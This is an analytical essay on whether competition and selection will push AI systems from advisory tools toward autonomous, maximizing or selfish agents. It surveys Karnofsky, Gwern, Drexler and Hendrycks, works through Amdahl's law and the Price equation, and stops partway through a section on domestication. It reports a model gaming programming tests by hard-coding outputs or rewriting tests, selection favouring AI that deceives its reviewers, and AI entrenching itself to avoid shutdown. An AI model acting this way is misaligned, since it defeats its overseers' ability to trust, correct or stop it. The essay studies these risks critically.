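# Competition as an argument that AI systems will become optimizers

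## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often make the competition argument. In its simplest form, it starts with companies competing for customers and armies competing for victories. A company or army that uses more capable AI, and lets it act with less supervision, beats one that does not. The losers copy the winner or disappear. After enough rounds, the AI still in use is the kind that acts on its own and pursues its goals as hard as it can.

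The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use AIs that act will outcompete people who use AIs that only advise. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes the same process as natural selection among AI systems. If they are right, showing that an AI adviser would be safe doesn't help much, because anyone who settled for one would lose to competitors using AIs that act.

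The premises of the simple version concern capability and supervision, but its conclusion is about goals and how single-mindedly a system pursues them. Much of the dispute is about whether those premises support that conclusion, and the usual vocabulary tends to make the gap between them hard to see.

### Tools and agents

The contrast between "tool" and "agent" AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, about the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records the call and the six weeks of emails that followed. On 15 May Karnofsky compared the AI he had in mind to Google Maps, which gives you a route to your destination but does not drive your car. If you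 don't like the route, you add a constraint and get another.

Three days later he wrote the idea out as a short program. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. It goes through the possible actions one by one, predicts from a fixed body of data what each would lead to, scores the prediction, and keeps whichever action has the highest score so far. With *A* for the set of actions, *D* for the data, *f* for the prediction and *U* for the utility function, the program finds

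*a\** = the action *a* in *A* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is largest.

Its last line is an instruction to report *a\**. Replace "report" with "execute" and the same program is an agent.

Karnofsky focused on that replacement in a long critique of the Singularity Institute the following year. Gwern dates the critique to 2013, but *Tool AI*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, dates it to 11 May 2012 and lists a reply by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky a month later. In the 2012 version, tool and agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so he saw no reason a very intelligent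 system would have to be an agent. He expected a tool to be far safer and still extraordinarily useful, perhaps enough to work out how to build a safe agent later.

A tool AI is a system that gives information or recommendations and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI takes actions itself, over several steps, without a person approving each one. Many systems fall in between, such as one that searches freely but asks before it spends money.

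Tallinn raised the competition argument almost at once. On 25 May 2011 he asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups, each with its own superhuman version of Google Maps. He suggested that each group would feel enormous pressure to improve its system's predictions, to cut the time the system sat idle waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but doubted that it mattered much. He thought a drawn-out contest among reckless owners was very unlikely, because the first to switch on such a system could use its advice to develop superweapons and take control. He also thought a greedy owner wouldn't want to let the AI rewrite itself and act in the world. In 2012 he allowed that people might race to build agents, but he thought this called for security measures to stop them.

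Tallinn's second pressure, the one about idle time, is a simple version of the competition argument for agents. Waiting for a person takes time that a rival can save by not waiting. But this is only a reason to remove the person, and it doesn't establish what the system should then be trying to do.

Karnofsky later became less confident in tools, for a different reason. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once guessed that AI experts seemed unworried because of the tool-agent distinction, but had since concluded that they had no such strong reason. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but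 saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. This isn't evidence about competition, because a developer with no rivals would have the same reason to build agents.

### Acting, pursuing a goal, maximizing

Suppose an office has an AI system book its business travel. Someone needs to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, on a flight that costs less than 400 euros and leaves no earlier than seven. The system searches the airlines' sites in a fixed order, buys the first flight that fits, books a hotel near the meeting and fills in the calendar, all without anyone's approval. It is clearly an agent AI, but it doesn't maximize anything. It stops searching once it finds a flight that fits, even though the next site might have one for 60 euros less.

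A satisficer, a term Herbert Simon introduced to economics, is a system or firm that stops searching once it finds a result that is good enough. A maximizer is a system that picks the option scoring highest on one consistent objective across the situations it meets. If the travel system had such an objective, say the lowest possible travel bill, it would have to check every site, compare trains with planes, and consider options nobody listed, like talking the client into a video call or using a discount code that belongs to another company.

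Goal-directed systems fall in between. They steer toward an outcome in a range of circumstances, and the more capable ones change the plan when something blocks it, as a travel system does when it rebooks around a strike. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they do this without taking every effective opportunity to bring the outcome about. Strict utility maximization requires more computation than any physical machine could perform, so on her account every real goal-directed system, including a person, is a pseudo-agent at best. Real systems can still be compared by how close they come to maximizing utility, and "optimizer-like" below describes those that come close.

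Grace's examples range from a thermostat at one end to a machine near the other that pursues a room temperature of 68 degrees so strongly that it buys research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire. She also imagines a machine that tidies a house by following an enormous number of if-then rules. It works reliably in the house its designers had in mind, but it doesn't search for ways to make houses tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to discover a strange new one. A more capable example is an AI that works to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts, plans and weighs comparative advantage, but it never tries to manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology, because it is designed to behave as a person in that job would.

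A program can also contain a maximizing search without acting on the result. Google Maps, for example, searches for the best-scoring route but takes no action on it. Karnofsky denied that this made the whole program a maximizer, since the user can change the parameters at will and no single quantity drives it. Tallinn was less comfortable with the search itself. He thought a powerful optimizer would be safe only if it and all its parts were "parameter-sufficing", his term for roughly what Simon meant, and it had limited contact with its environment. He added that a maximizing algorithm is easier than a parameter-sufficing one.

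### As-if maximization

As-if maximization is behavior that matches what a maximizer would do although nothing inside the system maximizes. Suppose the bakers on a street set prices by habit. One adds a fifth to cost, another a third and another a half, and none of them has ever worked out which markup earns the most. If only the most profitable bakeries can pay the rent, then after some years the survivors will charge roughly what a profit-maximizing baker would have charged, at least if one of the habits was near the best price to begin with.

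The competition argument has to name an objective in advance, such as profit, tasks completed or battles won, so that a system's behavior can be checked against it. Without a fixed objective, calling a system an optimizer is empty, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function that scores exactly those twitches highest. As *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, since not all behavior is goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but holds that Shah overlooks an important link between consistent preferences and goals.

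As-if maximization is also limited to the conditions that shaped it. If flour triples in price overnight, a baker who really maximizes will work out a new price, while one who adds a third out of habit may set a very bad one. The worry about maximizing AI is largely about unfamiliar situations and unforeseen strategies, where a system that only resembles a maximizer under familiar conditions could behave quite differently from a real one.

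### Four conclusions

With these terms in place, the single conclusion of the simple argument breaks into four, which ask for progressively more.

| Conclusion | Competition favors AI systems that… | What this would mean for the travel system | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy claim | act without step-by-step approval | It books and pays without asking | Users who drop approval steps do better than users who keep them |
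| Goal claim | plan toward objectives over long periods | It runs the year's travel budget and replans when prices rise | Systems with long plans displace systems that do one short task at a time |
| Maximizing claim | behave as maximizers | It goes on cutting costs after it has met the budget, by whatever route works | Systems that serve one objective consistently, in very different situations, displace those that stop at "good enough" |
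| Selfishness claim | promote their own spread or power at human expense | It steers the office into contracts that make it hard to replace | Systems that entrench themselves spread even where their users lose by it |

If a thousand offices stopped requiring approval for each booking and saved money, that would be good evidence for the autonomy claim, because it would show that the delays had cost more than the mistakes. It would be little evidence for the goal claim, since the system in the Lisbon case finished its job in minutes and kept no plan afterwards. Evidence that offices prefer a system with a year-long plan would support the goal claim but wouldn't settle the maximizing claim, because a system can plan to meet a budget and stop once it does. Even a system that maximized the office's savings wouldn't have to be selfish, since it might recommend replacing itself with something cheaper.

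Each conclusion needs its own evidence, although evidence for an earlier one can lend a little support to later ones. For example, a system that isn't allowed to act has few chances to pursue anything for a year, so more autonomy makes the later conclusions more plausible. A later conclusion can also hold when some earlier ones don't. A computer worm harms its hosts as it spreads, yet it has no long-term plan and no consistent objective in the sense above.

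### Foresight and selection

"Competition favors X" can describe two different processes. In one, people choose a design because they foresee an advantage in it. A system administrator describes doing this routinely in a comment on Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. This deliberately turns a tool into an agent, but within limits, since the administrator could not see a system administrator wanting a program that improves itself.

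The other process is selection, in which some variants spread and others shrink because of how they perform. Suppose a company tries forty versions of the instructions for its customer-service AI, keeps the five with the highest customer renewal rates, and writes the next forty by varying those five. Nobody at the company needs to know why the five work, and the reason may be that they flatter people. Selection requires inheritance, which means that traits carry over from one version to the next by copying, imitation or reuse. It also requires enough rounds for the differences to add up.

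Real markets involve both foresight and selection, but the two support different conclusions. Foresight can affect a single decision, but it misleads people when they misjudge the advantage, and it tends to stop where they see a danger to themselves. Selection can produce traits that no one asked for, but it requires more than one round. Karnofsky's 2011 scenario, in which the first owner of a powerful system takes control of the world, involves a lot of foresight and almost no selection, because the contest ends before anything can spread.

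Economists have already debated this argument, so economics is an obvious place to look for a test of it. The standard theory of the firm assumes that firms maximize profit, and critics objected that real managers do not calculate that way. Defenders replied that competition eliminates firms that fall far short of maximum profit, so an economist may treat the survivors as maximizers however their managers make decisions. Armen Alchian, Sidney Winter and Tjalling Koopmans examined when that reply holds. The idea of a maximizing AI has related origins. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) observes that the rational, utility-directed agent in writing about superintelligence began as an idealized model of human decision makers.

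The economists' defense, however, treats firms as the unit of selection, meaning the thing whose variants spread or shrink. If only profit-maximizing firms survive in a market, it does not follow that the market has selected maximizing software. Grace remarks that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and a profit-maximizing firm may well want the same from its AI.

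## Why an AI that acts is expected to beat one that advises

A company may want its software to follow rules but not to stop and ask permission. Gwern gives two reasons to expect that such a company will switch from tools, which advise, to agents, which act. The economic argument is that the person who approves each action is slow and expensive, and adds less as the AI improves. The intelligence argument is that a system that chooses what data to gather, what to compute and which tools to use will also become better at answering questions. If only the economic argument were right, a cautious buyer could pay extra for a tool and get equally good advice, but if the intelligence argument is also right, the tool's advice will be worse.

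### Human approval as the slow step

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then for the whole job

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose an insurer's software spends ten minutes on each claim and an employee then spends ten minutes checking the result, so *p* is one half. If the insurer buys software that is ten times faster, a claim takes 11 minutes instead of 20, about 1.8 times the original speed. Even infinitely fast software would only double the original speed, because the employee still needs ten minutes. If the insurer uses the tenfold faster software and the employee checks only one claim in ten, the average claim takes two minutes, and the process is ten times faster than it was originally. With no checking, it is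 20 times faster.

With the old software the employee accounted for half the time, and with the new software it is ten elevenths. This is why Gwern expects the pressure to remove people to grow as AI gets better, even if the AI that replaces them is worse in some other way. (The essay's own illustration is slightly off. Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by 11%, not 10%.)

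But Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. The insurer could hire ten employees and let the software start on new claims while they check the old ones. It would then finish a claim every minute, with every claim checked. Each customer would still wait 11 minutes, but few would mind that for an insurance claim. The main burden of review would be the employees' wages. Delay is a serious problem when each step has to wait for approval of the one before, as in a long programming task, or when a rival can take the opportunity in the meantime.

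When review is mainly a cost, a firm should drop it if the chance that it catches an error, multiplied by the loss that error would cause, is less than what the review costs. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches an error in 1% of cases. If each error would cost $200, review prevents an average of $2 in losses per case, so the firm should drop it. If each error would cost $10,000, review prevents an average of $100 in losses per case, so the firm should keep it. The break-even loss is $500, so an insurer could let the software pay small claims by itself and have an employee check the large ones.

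Better AI raises the stakes at which review is worthwhile. If the software improves until a reviewer catches an error in only one case out of 2,500, reviewing a $10,000 case saves an average of $4, which is less than the review costs. Reviewers can also get worse as they come to rely on the machine, like drivers who follow GPS directions without looking up. Gwern's best example of reviewers who do harm is "advanced chess", in which each team combines humans and computers. At first, grandmasters picked most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

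Chess is unusually well suited to removing the human because its rules define what counts as winning. In other work, people are still finding out what they want. For example, Drexler argues that satisfying human wishes is part of the task in engineering design, so human oversight adds value.

The break-even rule also depends on whose losses it counts. If a $10,000 error costs the insurer $200 and the customer the rest, an insurer that counts only its own losses will drop a review worth $100 per case to the two of them combined. Competition can therefore lead insurers to drop reviews that are worth keeping, unless the law makes them pay for the whole error.

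### Trading faster than people can react

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is the example that best suits the economic argument. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of the London Stock Exchange's message traffic from 2015, including the failed orders that show who lost each race to trade at an out-of-date price. Each of the 100 largest stocks had about one race per minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading in those stocks. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times longer.

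The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. A firm that required a person to approve each order would earn none of that money.

These races happen partly because exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and process them together in an auction. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs that end the races would lower the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade on demand, by 17%. So the reward for speed comes from a rule that people could change. But changing it wouldn't bring back human approval, because even with only one auction per second, nobody would have time to look at thousands of orders.

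Gwern mentions the brokerage Knight Capital as an example of what can go wrong when a firm can't keep many people in the loop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's stock orders. On 1 August an obsolete function on that server began sending orders without keeping track of how many the market had already filled. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

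Senior staff watched the positions build up at the opening. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on people, did not show them the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Federal rules already required automatic controls, and the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

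Knight's loss fits Gwern's point that people have trouble intervening in a process this fast, but it doesn't show that competition forces traders to do without limits. An automatic cap on the firm's total position could have prevented most of the loss without human intervention. Knight's router was an ordinary program with a bug, so the case is relevant to the claim about autonomy but has little to do with goals.

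### Acting in order to know more

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a part fails, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them to find the answer to within a degree or so. A system that chooses its own tests can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After ten tests the range is less than a degree wide, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. In general, if the permitted error is *ε*, choosing the tests reduces the number needed from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

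Gwern's intelligence argument extends this idea to nearly everything an AI system does. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to work on a hard problem. They learn faster when an algorithm picks the training examples, and algorithms can also help design the next network. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that had never come up in the human games.

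Gwern also sees a safety problem with systems that learn only from experts. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what to do after such a mistake. A tool that has learned only from those records can be useless outside routine situations. Gwern concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

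Gwern's argument uses "action" to cover many different things. When a network concentrates on part of an image, it is doing arithmetic, and if it then prints a recommendation and leaves the rest to a person, it is still a tool AI. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could have advised a human player. The engineer could run all ten temperature tests herself, on the system's advice. Most of Gwern's examples show that developers gain by letting a system make choices while it computes or trains, but not that the finished product has to act on its own.

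The intelligence argument is stronger when a system needs many actions in the outside world to learn or to answer well. One of Gwern's examples is a robot arm. A collection of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so the robot has to try something, see how it went and try again. A system that answers a hard question by running forty searches would be too slow to be useful if someone had to approve each search.

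YouTube, which Gwern cites as a company that replaced a tool with an agent, is better evidence for the goal claim than for the autonomy claim. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next, and was replaced by one that learns by reinforcement. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system considers the later effects of a recommendation, which predictive models ignore. The old system also made recommendations without anyone approving each one, so the switch changed how far ahead the system looked, not how much autonomy it had.

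### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents never do worse. An agent can always decline to do anything except communicate, and then it is a tool. So it can match the tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. In symbols, let *T* be the strategies that only communicate, *A* all the strategies open to an agent, and *U* the value to the user. Since *T* is part of *A*,

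the highest *U* in *A* ≥ the highest *U* in *T*.

The inequality is correct, because adding options to a list can't lower the best score on it. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while buyers have to choose between products that exist.

An existing agent may not know when to hold back. Gwern acknowledges this and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and enough time for its experiments to be worthwhile. Suppose a travel system saves an office €10 of staff time per booking by paying without approval, but one time in a hundred it buys a €1,500 ticket to the wrong San José. Over a hundred bookings, it saves €1,000 and loses €1,500. The proof guarantees that an agent could do better by asking before it bought that ticket, but not that anyone has built such an agent.

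The proof also leaves out costs. An agent may need more training than a tool, along with access to accounts and protection against misuse. If acting adds only a little value, the cheaper tool can outcompete the agent.

More seriously, the argument holds only if *U* is the same on both sides. If the agent maximizes something other than the user's benefit, extra options let it get more of that at the user's expense. Gwern suggests that even Google Maps may be a "secret agent" of this kind, since Google presumably adjusts it to increase traffic and advertising revenue while drivers carry out its directions. A booking agent that earns commission from hotels, for example, could book the most expensive one, whereas a booking tool could only list it first, leaving the traveler free to pick another.

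A tool with the wrong objective can also do harm, by manipulating the person it advises. Drexler proposes to score advice by what would happen if the client followed it. The score then doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the system gains nothing by being persuasive. But competition can make a tool worse without making it an agent. Drexler admits that if developers compete on demand for their advice, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful.

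Finally, being unable to act can be valuable. There is less reason to threaten a bank clerk who can't open the safe at night. Similarly, a malicious web page can't get a system to send money if the system has no access to any. Training an agent not to send money is weaker protection than denying it access, because attackers can look for ways around the training.

### Tools that recommend becoming agents

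Even if nobody plans to turn a tool into an agent, the tool might recommend it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could involve complicated steps that create an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

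One commenter objected that a tool with a limited task has no reason to do this. Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells, and a tool that has to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits only the tool's own activity, so the plan can still involve an agent. He also acknowledged that the main question was how far a toy example like his applies to real systems.

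This argument assumes that the agent is the better plan, which Gwern's arguments are meant to show, and that the owner will accept the recommendation. An owner who is losing to rivals may accept it more readily, but the argument doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist could get the same recommendation. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

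In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book on the danger of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI companies are already trying to build agents because it makes business sense, since users want them and investors are excited. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and they point to similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI. These announcements are good evidence of what companies are trying to do, but much weaker evidence that customers do better with agents.

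Yudkowsky and Soares add that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not the developer wants that. If so, a company that only wanted better answers could still end up with something more like an agent.

### Forklifts and services

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the link between intelligence and agency. He thinks language models can supply intelligence in the way a forklift supplies strength. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. Developers spend the vast majority of the computing power on training a model to predict how a sequence continues. In Barak's view, this produces a general problem-solver with no goals of its own, which many different agents, human or artificial, can then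 use.

This is a good reply to the intelligence argument, because it describes a system that became very capable mostly by predicting static data. It is a weak reply to the economic argument. Barak himself says that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a suitable prompt can turn the predictor into an agent. If that step is small compared with building the predictor, agents are cheap to make, and a company that has already paid for a predictor has good reason to turn it into one. The step would also determine what the system does, even though it adds little to the system.

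Drexler challenges the competition argument more directly. He points out that customers and armies value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. A large collection of AI services, including one that develops new services, could provide everything people would want from a single all-purpose agent. He concludes that economic and military competition gives nobody a compelling reason to build an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

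Many of the AI services Drexler describes are agents, although Gwern summarizes his view as a prediction that narrow tool AI will win. Drexler expects competition to put AI in control of limited tasks where speed is critical, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he expects senior people to keep strategic decisions, which allow more time and have higher stakes. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options, and that in an emergency the person can quickly choose one by gut feeling.

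Drexler also distinguishes between ways people can be involved in AI research. Someone who takes part in the work can be a slow step, in the terms of Amdahl's law, but someone who sets its objectives or monitors it from outside need not be. He makes this claim about basic AI research, where results don't directly affect the outside world. Knight Capital is a good reason not to extend it to everything, because its staff were monitoring from outside the loop and the firm had already lost the money by the time they stopped the orders.

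Choosing quickly from a menu has a similar weakness. A person who trusts the menu and has a minute to decide won't catch many errors, and such a reviewer is hard to justify under the break-even rule.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, objected to replacing general intelligence with specialized programs because he thought the economy had too many tasks, and they changed too quickly, for anyone to write a program for each. Drexler answers that AI can automate the writing of those programs. But a single language model can now do a huge range of tasks, which weakens Drexler's claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. Drexler also wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

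### Reinforcement learning since 2024

Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and have it attempt problems, often with tools such as a web browser. Then they adjust it so that the behavior that led to success becomes more likely.

Reinforcement learning has made models better at solving problems and carrying out tasks, as Gwern's intelligence argument predicts. But it works because the pretrained predictor already knows so much. A network that started from nothing would almost never complete a programming task, so it would have no successes to learn from. Gwern agrees that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". These systems therefore still depend on the predictor, which Barak calls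 a forklift, although his estimate of its share of the computing power dates from 2023 and becomes less accurate as developers use more of it for reinforcement learning.

Drexler's predictions have also had mixed results. A coding agent that finishes its task and stops is a bounded service of the kind he described. But he also argued that optimizing a system more strongly for a bounded task constrains its behavior more, because an optimized system has no time to spare for anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares note, citing Anthropic's own report, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests. These were efficient ways to pass, and optimization had tied the model closely to what the tests measured, which was not quite what its users wanted.

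Agents can also now work for longer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks AIs can complete and has found that this length is growing exponentially. Approving every step of a longer task takes much more time. If a programming task takes 200 actions and a person needs a minute to approve each one, approval alone takes more than three hours. A company can avoid this by letting the agent work alone and having a programmer review the finished code. The system is then an agent AI, but a person still decides whether to use the code.

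## Whether natural selection applies to AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that some AI systems will spread faster than others whatever their developers intend, and that the ones that spread fastest will tend to be selfish. Selection can happen without a deliberate decision, whereas a company that stops approving its coding agent's every step has usually decided that the approvals cost too much.

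The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. A few careful developers could build AI that is altruistic toward people, but Hendrycks expects others to build less altruistic AI that outcompetes it.

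### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin to argue that natural selection will operate on AI. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to languages, business practices or software.

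AI systems easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. An army, a bank and a student want different things from AI, so developers and users adapt it in different directions. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify existing models or, when training from scratch, reuse architectures and data that worked before. Some systems spread faster because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

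Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of the same process in ordinary software. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a rival's browser even though browsers don't reproduce.

Natural selection among AI systems could also be fast, since its effect depends on the number of generations, not years. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that redesign themselves so quickly that many generations pass within minutes. Today, training a large model takes months, but a company can write and test new instructions for one in an afternoon.

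### Why selfish systems would win

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as behavior that increases an individual's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. For example, a male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, because their mother will then mate again sooner. Even if no lion understands why, a gene that made males kill their rivals' cubs would spread at the expense of one that made them care for all cubs.

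The AI equivalents include persuading overseers to grant more freedom, becoming so embedded in a power grid or a person's life that nobody dares switch the system off, and following weaker rules than competitors do. Altruism can also evolve, mainly among relatives and among animals that can return favors, but Hendrycks doubts that this will protect people from AI far more capable than they are. Such an AI might eventually not need people's help, which even a selfish person needs to get most things done.

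This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper would also count as selfish. A reader of *AI and Evolution*, Hendrycks's own summary of the paper, objected that the evolutionary and everyday senses of altruism differ in the case of parental care. A bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks is spreading its own genes, yet it is hardly selfish in the everyday sense. Similarly, an AI that spreads because it serves its customers well is promoting its own spread, but the selfishness claim requires that it spread at people's expense.

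Hendrycks also anticipates the objection that people choose which AI systems to copy, which would make the process artificial selection, like cattle breeding. In an appendix, he argues that people selecting AI for its competitiveness is itself natural selection. That is a fair description of a company that will go bankrupt unless it uses the most profitable agent available, since its managers have little real choice. But it doesn't establish which traits are competitive. If customers leave as soon as they catch an agent lying, natural selection in this sense will favor honesty.

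### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / mean *w*.

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Δ*z* is the average difference between its copies and itself. E is the average over the population, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The first term is therefore the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

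Suppose half of all agents are highly autonomous (*z* = 1) and half are not (*z* = 0). Users make an average of 1.2 copies of each autonomous agent and one copy of each of the others. Copying 100 agents therefore produces 60 autonomous copies and 50 others, so the autonomous share rises from 50% to 54.5%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.05 and the mean of *w* is 1.1, so the first term is 0.05/1.1, or 4.5 percentage points. The second term is zero because every copy is identical to its original.

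Now suppose designers, worried about accidents, remove the trait from a tenth of the autonomous copies. That leaves 54 autonomous agents out of 110, so the share falls to 49.1%. Selection still raises the share by 4.5 points, but the designers' changes lower it by 5.5.

If both pressures continue unchanged, the autonomous share falls gradually to 40%, where they balance. If the designers had removed the trait from more than a sixth of the copies each time, the trait would eventually have disappeared. If they had done nothing, its share would have passed 85% after ten rounds. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, because the agents vary, most copies resemble their originals, and autonomous agents leave more copies. The trait can still spread, settle at a stable share or disappear.

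For Hendrycks, any similarity between one version and the next is enough for inheritance. This makes the condition very easy to meet, but it also lets designers make the second term as large as they like, whether to reinforce selection or oppose it. The system administrator who gives a reliable program the power to act adds autonomy during copying, which would make the trait spread faster than it would through selection alone. Predicting the outcome requires an explicit model of who copies what, who changes it and why. The economist Tyler Cowen has demanded an explicit model from people who warn about AI.

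In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Biologists can often rely on Ronald Fisher's theorem that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, and so never falls. In the first version of the example above, the average number of copies would go from 1.1 to about 1.109.

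This guarantee disappears when AI systems design their successors, because a system that earns plenty of computing power may still design bad successors. Fitness can decline along a line of descent until it reaches zero. Harris therefore measures the long-run growth of a system's descendants instead of its immediate success. He proves that fitness approaches the highest level within reach, also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

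High fitness isn't necessarily good for people. Suppose reviewers allocate computing power by scoring each system, and the score is its real usefulness plus any extra usefulness it tricks them into seeing. A system with 7 points of real usefulness and 2 of deception beats an honest one with 8. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution will select for both capability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. That would remove the reviewers who can be deceived, but a model can cheat an automatic grader too, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed when it tended to rewrite programming tests.

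*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that AI's reproduction depends on what people give it in return. Under this assumption, selection can favor a mixture of aligned and self-directed behavior when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind of behavior would alone.

### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only minimum conditions and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They borrow this idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurate copying is, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck.

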